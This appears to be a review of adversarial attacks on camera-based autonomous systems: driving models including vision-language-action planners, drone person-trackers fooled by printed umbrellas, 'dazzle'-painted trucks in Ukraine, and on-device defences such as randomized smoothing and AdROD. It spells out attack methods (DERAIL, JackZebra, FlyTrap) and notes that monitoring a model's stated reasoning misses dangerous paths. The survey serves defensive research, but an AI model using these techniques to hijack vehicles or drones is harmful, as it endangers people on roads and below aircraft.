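*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, and TransFuser, a specialized driving network that combines camera images with lidar. The attack uses an image generator to encode the camera image, alters the encoding and turns it back into an image. The alterations are those that most change the driving model's internal features, especially for the road ahead. The resulting image looks more natural than one with ordinary adversarial noise.

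The attack counted as successful if the predicted path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. It succeeded on 87.1% of daytime images for SimLingo and 88.2% of highway images for TransFuser. TransFuser's lidar gave it little protection, even though the attack changed only the camera image. An older attack, DiffAttack, succeeded about equally often against both models, at 60.0% and 60.1%. A third, PerC-AL, succeeded on 71.4% of images for SimLingo and 97.1% for TransFuser, but it severely distorted TransFuser's images.

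The two models were tested on different images, so these figures are only roughly comparable. The new attack needs the gradients of part of the target network and access to the camera feed. It also takes 6.7 seconds per image, far too slow to attack a moving car frame by frame.

Training on driving data may improve robustness more than size does. In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) altered driving videos using a surrogate model and showed them to three models. The attack succeeded 46% to 47% of the time against Dolphins, which is specialized for driving, but 84% to 97% against the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL. However, the test measured how many words changed in the model's answer, so a model that answers in stock phrases would look robust, and a harmless rewording could count as a successful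 attack.

Robustness can vary more between individual designs than between broad categories. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024) attacked three earlier and smaller end-to-end networks, using a single perturbation for a whole video. It shifted the steering by an average of 29° in one network, 26° in another and only 3.5° in the third. Comparing one large model with one small model is therefore not enough to isolate the effect of size.

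### Does stated reasoning make a model safer?

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reasoning and the path in NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 depend on each other. The tests left the images unchanged and corrupted the text input with scrambled words, odd capitalization and wrong characters, as a faulty speech-to-text system might.

In closed-loop simulation, the team applied one random corruption per decision, without searching for the most harmful one. These corruptions disrupted the car's path in up to 72% of runs and changed the meaning of the reasoning in up to 62%. A path counted as disrupted if the car spent a sustained stretch farther from its reference route than it did with clean text. This is less serious than a crash, but collisions also became more common. When the team could try many corruptions on a recorded scene, it changed the reasoning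 up to 89% of the time.

The reasoning and the path were only weakly linked. The path often stayed the same when the reasoning changed, and some large changes to the path occurred with almost no change in the reasoning. Software that reads the reasoning to detect an attack would therefore miss some dangerous paths and raise false alarms about safe ones. This weakens the argument that stated reasoning provides an extra check, although the experiment did not include attacks on images.

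### DERAIL: changing which path the planner selects

Some end-to-end planners start with a fixed set of candidate paths, score each one using the camera images, and follow the path with the highest score. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) presents DERAIL, an attack on these planners. If a path that brakes scores 3.0 and one that continues into the car ahead scores 2.8, the attack only has to change the gap by slightly more than 0.2 to make the planner follow the second path.

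Selecting the highest score is a sudden switch, so it gives the attacker no useful gradient. During the search, DERAIL replaces the selected path with a weighted average of all the candidates:

τ̂ = Σᵥ softmax(βℓ)ᵥ τᵥ

Here τᵥ is a candidate path, ℓᵥ is its score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A larger β gives more weight to the highest-scoring paths. The attack changes the image to push this average path far forward, toward the edge of the road, or into abrupt changes of speed. During testing, the planner selects a single path as usual.

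The digital attack was white-box and used 20 PGD steps at ε = 8/255 on the front camera image. The team also trained adversarial patches and pasted them digitally onto vehicles 5 to 10 meters ahead. The table gives collision rates in percent, averaged over the recorded drives in each test.

| Planner (candidate paths) | Digital test: no attack | Ordinary PGD | DERAIL | Patch test: no patch | Random patch | DERAIL patch |
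|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (20) | 1.0 | 9.1 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP (4,096) | 11.3 | 29.8 | 50.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug (8,192) | 9.5 | 30.7 | 45.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense (16,384) | 7.9 | 8.0 | 25.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

Ordinary PGD, which maximizes the planner's training loss, barely changed GTRS-Dense's collision rate, although it raised the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 1.0% to 10.7%. DERAIL more than tripled the collision rate. A test using only ordinary PGD would have badly underestimated the collision risk. GTRS-Dense scores each path for collision risk and other hazards, which may explain why it did best under the digital attack. But the attack corrupts the image features used to compute those scores, so they are not an independent check. None of the four planners applies a separate geometric check to the path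 it selects, though a finished car might.

Patches did less damage than the digital attack, reducing GTRS-Dense's overall driving score by 3.3% rather than 39.8%. The paper also reports a single drive on which a patch raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3% and GTRS-Dense's from 8.3% to 33.3%. A random patch on the same drive raised DiffusionDrive's rate to 25%. These rates are all multiples of one-twelfth, so the drive probably had 12 scenes and DiffusionDrive went from two collisions to four. The averages over many drives are much more reliable than these rates.

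Even those averages may overstate the danger from patches, because the team trained and tested each patch on the same drive. The planner also planned just one path per recorded scene, which the simulator then followed for a few seconds. A real car would replan as it drove and might correct the mistake, or it might see the patch again and repeat it.

DERAIL hardly transferred between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, and only weakly among the GTRS planners. Roadside patches have shown high transfer rates, but they are a different kind of attack. DERAIL's transfer test used small pixel changes, and DiffusionDrive shrinks its images to half the width and height that the GTRS planners use, which alters fine patterns. A large printed pattern is more likely to survive resizing. Bouzidi and colleagues did not test whether their patches transfer.

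### JackZebra: steering a car from the car in front

TCP's GPS rule kept Wong and colleagues' road patches from pushing it off its route. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, did divert TCP with a pattern that changes as the car moves. In their attack, JackZebra, the attacker drives about 12 meters ahead of the victim and shows the pattern on a screen on the back of the attacker's car.

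Before the drive, the attacker uses the model's weights to prepare five patterns, each meant to produce a different steering angle: 18° or 6° to either side, or straight ahead. One search improves each pattern while a second alters the surroundings and navigation signals to make it fail, so the final pattern should work in a wider range of conditions.

During the drive, a rear-facing camera tracks the victim, and the attacker's computer calculates

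steering correction = −k₁ × (distance from the attacker's route) − k₂ × (heading error)

where k₁ and k₂ are constants. The screen then shows the pattern whose steering angle is closest to this correction. If the victim starts to turn left at an intersection where the attacker wants it to go straight, the screen switches to a pattern that steers it right.

The team tested 39 diversions in CARLA, each with one to three intersections. An attack succeeded if the victim came within 6 meters of the attacker's chosen destination. JackZebra succeeded on 34 of the 39 against SimLingo and on the same number against TCP, a much smaller model without a language component. Across the two models, it succeeded in 25 of 26 attempts with one intersection and 20 of 26 with three. In a separate test on one route, it worked fully in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and lighting. Heavy rain blurred the pattern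 in two of the failures, and a low sun changed its colors in the third.

It is unclear how much of this success came from the patterns. The victim's steering changed in the intended direction after 73% of pattern switches for SimLingo and 78% for TCP, while chance would give about 50%. A driving model may also follow the car ahead whatever it displays, and the evaluation has no control in which that car shows an ordinary picture. The paper does not explain why TCP's GPS rule failed to stop the diversion.

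Patterns made for one version of TCP also worked on two others, which followed 79% to 100% of the attacker's route. This suggests that an attack could still work after a software update. But all the versions use the same type of image network, so the result doesn't suggest that an attack would work on another manufacturer's model.

For the physical test, the team put a phone screen on the back of one small DonkeyCar and had another follow it around two indoor tracks. The team always instructed the following car to go straight. In the first setting, its average steering angle was 1.4° to the right without a pattern, 20.5° to the left with the left pattern and 13.1° to the right with the right pattern. In the second, the right pattern changed the average from 0.3° to 10.0°.

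This test shows that the patterns can change a model's steering through a real screen and camera, but not that they can divert a real car to another destination. The screen showed the patterns in a fixed order instead of reacting to the victim, and the victim had no planned turn for the attack to override. The model also ran on a server that received images over Wi-Fi, so the test is weak evidence of how the attack would affect a model running on a car's own computer.

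### Has anyone attacked the version that would ship?

These studies attacked research versions of driving models, mostly on workstation or data center graphics cards, and LeapVAD relies on GPT-4 over the internet. None of them attacked a model that had been compressed for a car's computer.

DERAIL comes closest to testing how shortcuts in a driving model's design or training affect its robustness. It attacked DiffusionDrive, which generates its paths in two steps instead of the usual 20 or so, and GTRS-Aug, which learned partly from a teacher model. Both were vulnerable, but DERAIL did not compare either model with a slower or larger version of itself, so the results do not show whether the shortcuts made attacks easier.

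A compressed model probably keeps many of the original's weaknesses. Adversarial examples made for full-precision networks usually fool their 8-bit versions too. Orion-Lite, a distilled driving model, kept its teacher's image encoder. If most of the vulnerability is in the image encoder, as Fernandez and colleagues estimate, replacing only the language model would not remove it. RT-VLA, a small model distilled from SimLingo, learned to match SimLingo's image features, so SimLingo would be a good surrogate for developing attacks on it.

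Acceleration could also add a weakness. FlashDrive saves much of its time by predicting Alpamayo's short, formulaic reasoning several tokens at a time. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that corrupted text can make that reasoning longer. If the reasoning also became less predictable, FlashDrive would accept fewer tokens per pass and the car would wait longer for its next path. None of these studies measured that delay. But a developer might add a defence designed for vision-language driving models, such as *NutVLM* (2026), which could make the finished system harder to attack than the research version.

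All the successful attacks described here targeted research models or NVIDIA's openly released Alpamayo. None targeted the driving software of a production car. The attacks on production cars in the previous section targeted only sign recognition, so it is unknown how well a commercial end-to-end system would resist the attacks described here.

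## What has been shown against drones?

Researchers can test drones more fully than cars because anyone can buy small drones that steer themselves by camera, and these are cheap enough to crash. The best evidence comes from flight tests of drones that follow a person, in which a printed umbrella drew three consumer models toward the person holding it. In the war in Ukraine, Russian forces have painted stripes on trucks, apparently to confuse drones that use onboard computers to recognize targets, but nobody has published measurements of whether this works.

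### How a drone follows a person

The user selects a person on the screen, and the drone's software stores that part of the image as a template. In each new frame, a network called a single-object tracker searches near the person's last position for the best match to the template. It proposes several boxes, gives each a confidence score and passes the highest-scoring one to the controller. The controller turns the drone to keep the box centered in the picture and flies it forward or backward to keep the box at its original size.

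The size of the box therefore stands in for distance. As with the stop signs in the driving tests, a camera with focal length f shows a person of height s at distance d as fs/d pixels tall. If the drone starts 10 meters away, the controller tries to keep the box fs/10 pixels tall. Suppose a pattern makes the network report only 60% of the person's true height. At 10 meters, the box is then the size it would normally be for someone 16.7 meters away, so the drone flies forward. It stops when

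0.6 × fs/d = fs/10

which gives d = 6 meters. The 60% has to refer to height or width. A box with 60% of the true area would be about 77% of the true height, and the drone would settle at 7.7 meters.

The drone settles there only if the network keeps outputting the same fraction. If the fraction fell to 30% by the time the drone reached 6 meters, it would continue to 3 meters.

### FlyTrap: pulling the drone closer

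Earlier physical attacks on trackers used television screens, sheets of paper or projectors, often to make the tracker lose its target. When that happens, the drone's operator can select the target again. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) instead tried to bring the drone within reach. They aimed for three distances: 9 meters, to catch the drone with a net gun; 6 meters, to dazzle its stereo cameras with a projector; and 0.5 meters, to hit it.

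The team printed its patterns on umbrellas, which are large, nearly flat and easy to carry. The person opens the umbrella, points it at the drone and hides behind it. If the tracker then draws its box on part of the umbrella, the drone should settle at

d = λ × r × d₀

where d₀ is the starting distance, λ is the umbrella's size divided by the person's, and r is the box's size divided by the umbrella's. For a 1-meter umbrella and a person 1.7 meters tall, a box half as tall as the umbrella would bring the drone from 10 meters to 2.9 meters.

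To make a pattern, Xie and colleagues filmed people opening umbrellas and added the pattern to the footage digitally. They used the tracker's gradients to adjust the pattern until the tracker drew a small box in the middle of the umbrella with high confidence, because a controller may ignore a low-confidence one. As in earlier patch attacks, they varied the viewing angle, rotation, brightness and color while adjusting it.

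They also made a progressive version, which simulates the drone's approach and requires a small box at every distance. The simple pattern for one tracker, MixFormer, looks like a standing person. The tracker locks onto that figure, which takes up the same share of the umbrella at any distance. The progressive pattern looks more like a cascade of shapes, and the tracker locks onto a smaller part of it as the camera gets closer and captures more detail.

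For comparison, the team digitally put an ordinary photograph of the person on the umbrella. They scored each pattern by its average success on recorded video across thresholds from strict to lenient. Across four trackers, the progressive patterns scored 53.6%, the photographs 36.0% and the simple patterns 33.9%. With a new person in a new place, the progressive patterns scored 34.0%, while the photographs fell to 12.6%. An attacker who knows the tracker can therefore prepare a progressive pattern without knowing who will use it or where.

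### Tests with a known tracker

Xie and colleagues then built their own drone, which ran the tracker on an NVIDIA Jetson computer, and tested printed umbrellas from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 meters. The table shows the percentage of tests in which the drone ended up within each target distance.

| Tracker | Pattern | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | Simple | 100 | 100 | 0 |
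| MixFormer | Progressive | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SiamRPN, ResNet | Simple | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| SiamRPN, ResNet | Progressive | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SiamRPN, AlexNet | Simple | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| SiamRPN, MobileNet | Simple | 100 | 85.7 | 0 |

For safety, an experimenter carried the drone in these tests instead of flying it, moving it forward until the box regained its original size. The tests were still closed-loop, but they left out wind, speed and overshooting.

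The 9-meter results mean little, because some tests started closer than that. If the starting points were a meter apart, four of the seven were already within range. The 0.5-meter results are much stronger evidence, since every test began at least 6 meters away. They show that the progressive design brings the drone within arm's reach, not just closer. But an attack that works only 70% or 80% of the time could still succeed in all seven tests. The team also used a person and a place that appeared in the training videos.

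### Tests on drones already on sale

The team did fly three commercial drones, without knowing what networks they use. Each made ten flights.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

A dash means that the drone was already within that distance at the start. Xie and colleagues recorded the DJI Mini 4 Pro's control screen, which showed the tracking box shrinking onto part of the umbrella while the drone flew forward at 5 m/s and descended at 2.5 m/s. In a separate demonstration, they caught this model with a net gun. They suspect that the two lighter drones crashed because, without the DJI Mini 4 Pro's checks on the tracker's state, they rushed to catch up with a target that seemed to be moving away.

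Only the umbrella with the human-shaped MixFormer pattern worked. Those made for the SiamRPN trackers failed on all three drones. Xie and colleagues point out that SiamRPN uses convolutional networks, while MixFormer is a transformer, and that earlier research found that adversarial examples made on transformers transfer better. The human shape probably helped too, since any network that follows people has to recognize that shape. In digital tests between the four known trackers, the human-shaped pattern scored 18.2% on trackers it was not made for, compared with averages of 13.1% for the simple patterns and 4.0% for the progressive ones. The patterns that work best on a known tracker therefore seem to be the least useful against an unknown one.

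A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the drones in ten tests, so hiding behind an umbrella is not enough. Color does not explain the result either, because one of the failed patterns had a similar range of colors. But these comparisons do not show that the pattern had to be adversarial. On recorded video, a photograph of the target fooled MixFormer 46.3% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the human-shaped pattern. The tests on commercial drones did not include an umbrella with an ordinary picture of a person, which might have worked just as well.

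Even with that doubt, this result is stronger than any shown against a production car's driving. The attack changed where production drones flew, and it did not require the weights of their neural networks.

Checking the tracker's output for signs of an attack did not reliably help. PercepGuard, a defence that tests whether the tracker's box has the shape and movement of a pedestrian's, detected 60.7% of ordinary FlyTrap attacks. After the team optimized the patterns to produce boxes with human proportions, PercepGuard detected 2.8%. VOGUES, which compares the tracker with a separate detector and an estimate of the person's pose, still raised an alarm in 52.4% of cases, but it also did so for 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas. A drone that stopped at every alarm would therefore often stop when there was no attack.

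### Self-defence

Someone being stalked with a drone could use the umbrella to pull the drone close enough to catch, then use its flight logs to help identify the pilot. A suspect could capture a police drone the same way. The method would be a poor defence against a drone carrying explosives, because such a drone does its damage by getting close.

The method also requires some preparation and reasonably accurate aim. In simulation, the patterns still worked when the aim was off by about 10°, but they worked much less well at 30°. Carrying the umbrella is unlikely to attract much attention. Xie and colleagues surveyed 200 people in the United States, and 79% thought that using an umbrella on a dry day was acceptable. When shown nine umbrellas, only ten people picked the adversarial one as the most suspicious.

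### Attacks on navigation

Other drones use a network to choose where to fly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Marcello, 2025) summarizes Tian and colleagues' 2022 study of DroNet, a network that takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. In the study, the attacker knows the network's weights and alters the images as they travel over Wi-Fi. An attacker could not alter images this way on a drone that processes them on board, unless they had already broken into its software.

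Tian and colleagues' targeted attack searches for the smallest change to an image that moves the outputs by at least a chosen amount, τ. For example, changing the collision probability from 0.2 to 0.7 would meet τ = 0.5. The attack succeeded on 98.5% of images at τ = 0.5 and 89.2% at τ = 1. At τ = 1, however, the change averaged 25% of the image's overall magnitude, roughly four times what a budget of 8/255 would allow on an image of medium brightness, so it would often be visible.

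The attack also took 7.4 seconds per image on a workstation, far too slow for a drone in flight. A faster, untargeted method took about 0.1 seconds. It changes only the pixels that affect the outputs most, shifting each by a fixed amount. These small changes could move the collision probability from 0 to 1.

Adversarial training lowered the targeted attack's success at τ = 0.5 only from 98.5% to 92.2%, and it quadrupled the training time to 16.5 hours. Training a second network of the same design to copy the first helped more, reducing success at τ = 0.25 from 99.9% to 61.2% with the best setting. This method works by making the gradients smaller, so some of the apparent improvement could be gradient masking.

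All these results are component-level, because Tian and colleagues used recorded images. One false collision warning might only make a drone pause, and the next image could correct the error. Drones that avoid obstacles with stereo cameras may be vulnerable in a different way, because repeating patterns cause depth errors.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with bold white markings began to appear on social media. In *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) identified Ural and KAMAZ trucks with at least two designs: fairly straight zebra stripes and swirling leaf shapes. The paint covers most of the outside, including the wheels and tires. The photographs do not show how many trucks have it or whether a drone has ever missed one.

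The paint's purpose is inferred, though the inference is reasonable. A Russian blogger said the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply vehicles far behind the front. According to RFE/RL, the Hornet reportedly costs $6,000, and an operator can select an object, which the drone's software may have flagged, and leave the drone to strike it. In *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana, James Patton Rogers, who studies drone warfare at Cornell University, said the aim was "almost certainly" to make targeting harder.

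Nobody has published a measurement of the paint's effect. One of the Russian bloggers thought it unlikely to work on modern algorithms. A Ukrainian drone commander, Mykola Kolesnyk, said it would not prevent strikes "in any way", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and he has an interest in discouraging the practice. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that it was adapting to new camouflage but would not give details.

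In the nearest precedent, Russia laid car tires on the wings of its bombers in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tires on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognize a plane. Moore's opinion is better informed than most, but it is not a published test.

To test the paint properly, researchers would film the same truck with and without it, from the same distances and angles, and run the drone's own network on both sets of images. Counting destroyed trucks would be less reliable, because painted trucks may use more dangerous roads.

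### Unusual paint and optimized patterns

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, explains in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that the striped trucks are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they look unlike the trucks in the network's training images. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that military developers keep recognition narrow so that a network trained on military buses does not also pick out school buses. Narrow recognition could make unusual paint more effective.

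To make an optimized pattern like FlyTrap's, an attacker uses a network's gradients to produce a particular error. Someone painting stripes on a truck needs no network but can't control the result. The drone's network might miss the truck, or still recognize it from its outline and wheels. If the network reports only objects with a confidence of at least 50%, it still reports the truck when paint lowers its confidence from 90% to 60%, but not when paint lowers it from 60% to 40%. Paint is therefore most likely to help at long range or in poor light, when the network's confidence is already low.

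The FlyTrap tests give some reason to doubt that looking strange is enough to fool a drone, because the umbrellas that failed against the commercial drones also had strange patterns. However, those drones were following a target that someone had already selected, which is easier than finding a truck in a landscape. Once an operator has selected a striped truck, the stripes become part of the tracker's template and could make the truck easier to follow.

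Russian forces could try to optimize a pattern if they extracted the network from a captured drone or built a good surrogate. The photographs show no sign of this, and Newdick describes the paint as an improvised measure.

### How drone operators can respond

The most direct response is to retrain the network on striped trucks. Humphreys told RFE/RL that this would take thousands of images, after which the Russians could change the design and start the cycle again. The second, swirling pattern may already be such a change. Painting a truck is quicker than collecting images, retraining a network and updating every drone, so a pattern could be worth using even if it only works for a short time.

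Newdick suggests that retraining could also turn the stripes against the Russians, since drones could learn to hunt for them and nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, warned in the France 24 article that a network trained too heavily on one pattern might also flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. This matters because civilian and military vehicles share some of the roads that Ukraine attacks.

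Thermal cameras avoid much of the problem because they detect heat from the engine rather than visible color. Marijan expects the paint to offer very little protection if a drone relies mainly on thermal images. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, says the protection also depends on how the drone combines its cameras and whether the paint reduces the heat signature.

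Human operators can easily recognize a striped truck, and the stripes probably make it more noticeable to them. Brave1's spokesperson said that a human always authorizes a strike, although some experts believe the Hornet can find and attack targets by itself. Human oversight does not fully solve the problem, because an operator who supervises several drones and looks only at what the software flags may never notice a truck that the software misses. Jamming also limits how long an operator can help.

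### Decoys

Paint on a real target is meant to keep a network from recognizing it, while a decoy is meant to make the network recognize a false target. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete. It also sends cheap unarmed drones alongside armed ones, but these imitate the armed drones' radar signature, so their use does not test whether a decoy can fool a camera network.

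Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that armies should aim deception at automated recognition as well as at enemy commanders. Maurin, who served in Ukraine and founded a company that develops decoys, describes the effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, not an observed result. A new decoy might fool a network at first, but a network trained on confirmed examples could learn to label it as a fake.

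Maurin judges a decoy partly by whether the enemy spends more attacking it than it cost to make. By that measure, a fake truck that attracts one $6,000 Hornet would have to cost less than $6,000. A more expensive one could still be worthwhile if it let a real convoy through.

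## Which defences fit within the device's limits?

A defence on a car, phone or drone has to share the device's memory, processing time and power with the network it protects. The extra computation can happen during training, each time the device processes an image, or after the product is on sale. Training happens once, in a data centre, while a defence that runs on every image has to finish before the next decision. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri also judge defences by whether they adapt to new attacks and whether people can interpret what they do. Anyone who buys a device can study its defences, so the most informative results come from tests against attackers who know about the defence.

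### Defences built in during training

Adversarial training adds no delay or memory use on the device if the network stays the same size. Pruning an already robust network and Defensive Quantization also add neither, although Defensive Quantization helped little against multi-step attacks.

Adversarial training protects mainly against the attacks used in training. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, trained a small YOLO detector on stop signs with adversarial patches, then tested it on both stop signs and other objects. They compared it with several defences that run on every image, including their own, AdROD.

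The table gives the time per image as a multiple of the plain detector's, a standard detection score (mAP50) on ordinary images, and the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the object, mislabelled it or put the box in the wrong place.

| Defence | Time | Score, no attack | Stop sign, RP₂ | Stop sign, smooth patch | Person, square patch | Car, movable patch |
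|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 56.2 | 70.1 | 37.5 | 58.7 | 86.8 |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 1.0 | 53.9 | 15.3 | 9.3 | 64.6 | 50.4 |
| JPEG compression | 6.7 | 53.7 | 68.2 | 36.0 | 56.7 | 88.1 |
| LGS | 1.1 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 41.4 | 29.8 | 66.7 |
| SAC | 5.6 | 55.8 | 70.1 | 37.5 | 12.4 | 53.4 |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6 | 55.7 | 60.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 | 87.3 |
| AdROD, always on | 13.1 | 54.1 | 18.0 | 15.3 | 8.8 | 28.8 |

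Adversarial training on stop signs cut the success of the RP₂ attack from 70.1% to 15.3%, but the trained detector did slightly worse than an undefended one at detecting people with patches. A carmaker would have to train on every kind of object it wants to protect, and an attacker could still choose a pattern that the training left out.

### Filtering the image

The next four defences in the table are designed to remove a patch or limit its effect. JPEG compression discards fine detail. LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. SAC uses a second network to find the patch and cover it. ObjectSeeker runs the detector many times with different parts of the image hidden.

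Each of these defences fails when the patch looks different from those it was designed to stop. SAC works well on square, noisy patches but had no effect on either stop-sign attack in the table. LGS made the smooth patch more successful because that patch has few sharp edges to remove and the filter damages the rest of the picture.

Some defences are also too slow. The plain detector takes about 15 ms per image on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older NVIDIA module for robots and vehicles. At the ratios in the table, JPEG compression would raise that to about 100 ms and ObjectSeeker to 1.4 seconds.

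These are also best-case results, because the attacker prepared every patch in the table against the undefended detector, without knowing that a filter would be added.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows. Lin, Lou and colleagues, in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, use a version of the procedure that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019:

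1. Make 100 copies of the image, add different random noise to each, and classify them all. The most common answer becomes the candidate class.
2. Classify a new and much larger set of noisy copies, for example 100,000, and count how many receive the candidate class.
3. Use the count to calculate p, a cautious lower limit on the share of all possible noisy copies that would receive that class.
4. If p is above one half, return the class along with a certified radius R. Otherwise, give no answer.

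The radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise (its standard deviation) and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. No change to the image shorter than R can alter the majority vote.

The guarantee works because noise blurs the difference between two similar images. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ too. When δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the votes must stay the same. In the worst case, the share of votes for the correct class falls from p to

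Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.32. This radius limits the length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of its squares), not the change to each value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by about 1.5/255 gives a length of 0.32. The guarantee therefore falls well short of the usual limit of 8/255 per value. It covers patches even less well, since changing a square of 6 × 6 pixels by half the range gives a length of 5.2.

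The repeated classification also takes a lot of computing time. If a network takes 20 ms per image, 100 copies take 2 seconds when run one after another, and a car at 30 m/s travels 60 metres in that time. A chip with spare capacity could process several copies at once, but most devices have little of it.

Using fewer copies weakens the certificate. With σ at 0.25 and the 99.9% confidence level that Lin, Lou and colleagues use, the largest possible radius falls from about 0.95 with 100,000 copies to about 0.38 with 100, even if every copy gets the same answer.

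### A version that uses only integers

Ordinary randomized smoothing adds noise with fractional values, which a chip that handles only integers cannot process. Rounding the noise would let the chip run it, but the proof would no longer apply to the noise the device adds. Lin, Lou and colleagues instead draw the noise from a discrete version of the normal distribution, whose values the device can all represent, and prove a new guarantee for it. The device looks up Φ⁻¹ in a table and reports the square of the certified radius to avoid taking a square root.

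Researchers trained an 8-bit ResNet-20 on noisy CIFAR-10 images and compared it with a 32-bit version. On a desktop with an Intel i7 processor, certifying one image with 100,000 copies took 55.8 seconds at 8 bits and 194.4 seconds at 32 bits. The two versions had similar certified accuracy, which is the share of answers that are both correct and guaranteed at a given radius. This measure excludes images on which the method gives no answer.

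On an iPhone 11, the 32-bit version took over eight minutes to process a single image of only 32 × 32 pixels. Lin, Lou and colleagues report that the integer version is four to five times as fast, but it would still take roughly two minutes per image. That is too slow for steering a car or drone, though a phone could perhaps use the method to check one photograph overnight.

With only 100 copies, the integer version would take about 0.06 seconds on the desktop computer. That is fast enough for some uses, but using so few copies gives a smaller certificate on a tiny image.

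### AdROD: changing the detector on every frame

AdROD also combines many answers, but it varies the detector as well as the image. An attacker who copies a network from one device can normally prepare a patch that works against every other device running it. AdROD generates new detectors for each frame, so the attacker cannot know exactly which networks the patch has to fool.

The new detectors come from a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. It starts from random numbers, so every run gives different weights. A hypernetwork that wrote every weight of the YOLO detector would need 635 million parameters. Wu and colleagues instead keep the original weights Θ and generate only a small correction:

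Θ' = Θ + BA

Here B and A are narrow matrices that share an inner dimension of 4. For a layer with 256 × 256 weights, they contain 2,048 numbers in total instead of 65,536. Using them reduced the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters, still more than the roughly 7 million in the detector it protects.

The same random numbers also set how AdROD rearranges the pixels within each 4 × 4 block of the image. Each generated detector learns to recognise objects in images scrambled in its own way, but the scrambling breaks up the fine structure of a patch made for the normal image. On stop signs with a patch called SysAdv, the attack succeeded 61.3% of the time when only the weights varied, 49.8% when only the pixel order varied and 19.5% when both did. Scrambling the image for an ordinary detector raised the attack's success from 72.8% to 83.4%, because that detector had never been trained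 on scrambled images.

Wu and colleagues trained AdROD only on ordinary images, which probably explains why it works about equally well on stop signs, people and cars. In the always-on version, ten generated detectors examine every frame alongside the original. AdROD keeps their confident detections. It also keeps less confident ones where the detectors disagree most, because a patch tends to fool some of the ten and not others, which makes disagreement a sign of an attack.

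That version runs at 5.4 frames per second on the Jetson AGX Xavier, or 185 ms per frame, which is too slow for many driving systems. The on-demand version runs the ordinary detector with a tracker at 68.7 frames per second. If a tracked object suddenly goes missing for three frames, AdROD generates detectors one at a time until one finds the object again.

The on-demand version averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack, or 72 ms per frame, which is within the 100 ms that Wu and colleagues take as a typical deadline. But this average corresponds to running only three or four of the ten detectors. In the worst case, when none of the ten finds the object, a frame takes about as long as in the always-on version and misses the deadline.

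### How well AdROD held up

Wu and colleagues tested the defence outdoors by attaching a printed SysAdv patch to a stop sign and driving a camera toward it from 20 meters away. The undefended detector missed the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 meters and in every frame between 8 and 4 meters. Across all distances, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames against the always-on version of the defence and 5.8% against the on-demand version.

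AdROD did less well on recordings from a separate vehicle security challenge, where a wide-angle camera made the sign look smaller. Depending on the patch, the attack succeeded in 72% to 76% of frames without a defence, 22% to 31% against the always-on version and about 34% against the on-demand one.

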